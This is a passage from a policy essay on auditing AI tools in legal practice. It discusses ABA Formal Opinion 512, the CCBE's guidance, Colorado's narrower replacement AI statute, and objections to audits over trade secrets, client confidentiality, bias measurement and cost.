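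Mireille Hildebrandt, who led the COHUBICOL project, addressed that working group in 2023. In *AI for Cyberjustice* (Hildebrandt, 2023), she writes that before weighing risks and benefits, a buyer should ask which problems a tool solves, which it doesn't solve and which it creates in the longer run. She adds that accuracy, precision and recall measure whether the software meets its specification, but someone must also check whether the specification serves the real goal. The predictor in the worked audit could reach 95 percent accuracy and still be the wrong purchase for a legal-aid office that needs to find promising novel claims.

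The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's abilities and limits, but they don't have to become experts. They must get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. They should also consult the client when a tool's output will influence an important decision, for example when they use it to evaluate the likely outcome of litigation.

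The opinion comes close to recommending a small audit for contract work. If a lawyer has checked a tool's summaries of a sample of contracts by hand and found them accurate, the lawyer may not have to reread every contract in the set. This is sensible if the sample includes the unusual contracts. The opinion is advisory, because the states set and enforce the rules for lawyers, and it puts no duty on vendors. Because it concerns generative AI, it covers older classifiers and grant-rate charts only indirectly, through the same underlying duties.

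The CCBE, which represents Europe's bars, takes a similar approach. Its 2025 guide on generative AI starts from lawyers' duties of competence, confidentiality and independence. The CCBE is much stricter about software that police use to predict crime. In its reply to the Commission's consultation on high-risk systems, CCBE (2025) argues that such software's outputs aren't reliable evidence and should never justify an arrest.

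### Colorado removes legal services

Colorado came closest to regulating the decisions that worry Alexander. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required reasonable care and annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, including those used in decisions about legal services, but the state replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

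The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists seven fields: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The law firm ZwillGen notes that legal services are no longer covered. A law firm therefore has no duties under the law when it uses a forecast to turn away a Colorado resident as a client. An insurer that relies on the same forecast to decide her claim may still have duties, because the insurance category includes claims decisions.

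Within the seven fields, developers must give business customers a description of the tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. They must also announce significant updates and keep records, including version numbers, for at least three years. A person who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. Law firms could voluntarily adopt this definition of human review when they review refusals of new clients.

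The new law is weaker than the old one in other ways. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It doesn't require developers to publish error rates or test for bias, so a developer could comply fully without providing the figures that the worked audit produces.

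### Objections to audits

Vendors object that audits would expose trade secrets. The worked audit needs forecasts and court records but no source code, so the objection applies mainly to publishing the method. Colorado lets companies withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they are withholding something. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice required companies that claim secrecy to show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. An auditor under a duty of confidentiality could play a similar role.

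Client confidentiality is a stronger objection, especially for contract tools. Removing names from a merger agreement may not hide who the parties are. A firm can avoid sharing documents by running the test on its own systems and releasing only the totals, but outsiders then can't check the answer key. They can check it if the test uses public contracts, but these may differ from the firm's usual work, so a good audit would use both public contracts and the firm's own.

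Bias tests need information about people that court records often lack, and privacy law restricts collecting some of it. Auditors sometimes guess gender or ethnicity from names, but wrong guesses make real gaps look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the auditor misclassifies a random 20 percent of each as the other, a true gap of 20 percentage points will appear as 12. Voluntary surveys of the parties would be more accurate but would miss those who don't reply. Whether someone has a lawyer is easier to record and would be a good thing to test first.

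The worked audit would also cost $50,000 if two lawyers each spent 15 minutes on each of the 500 rulings, for a total of 250 hours at $200 an hour. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for complying with the high-risk rules. A large publisher could easily afford either sum, but a start-up or a small firm might not be able to. If 100 firms shared the worked audit, each would pay $500. Small vendors could begin with a sample of 100 cases and publish the wider margin of error.

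A lawyer's supervision doesn't replace an audit, though some lawyers may consider it enough because they remain responsible for the advice. Supervision works for errors a lawyer can see, such as a clause flagged for something it doesn't say. It works badly for a clause the tool never flagged or a ruling missing from its database, because nothing on the screen prompts her to look. Even visible errors can get through, as they often did in the experiment by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues. A lawyer needs an audit to learn, for example, that a tool misses half of the unusual clauses, and can then read the contracts herself.
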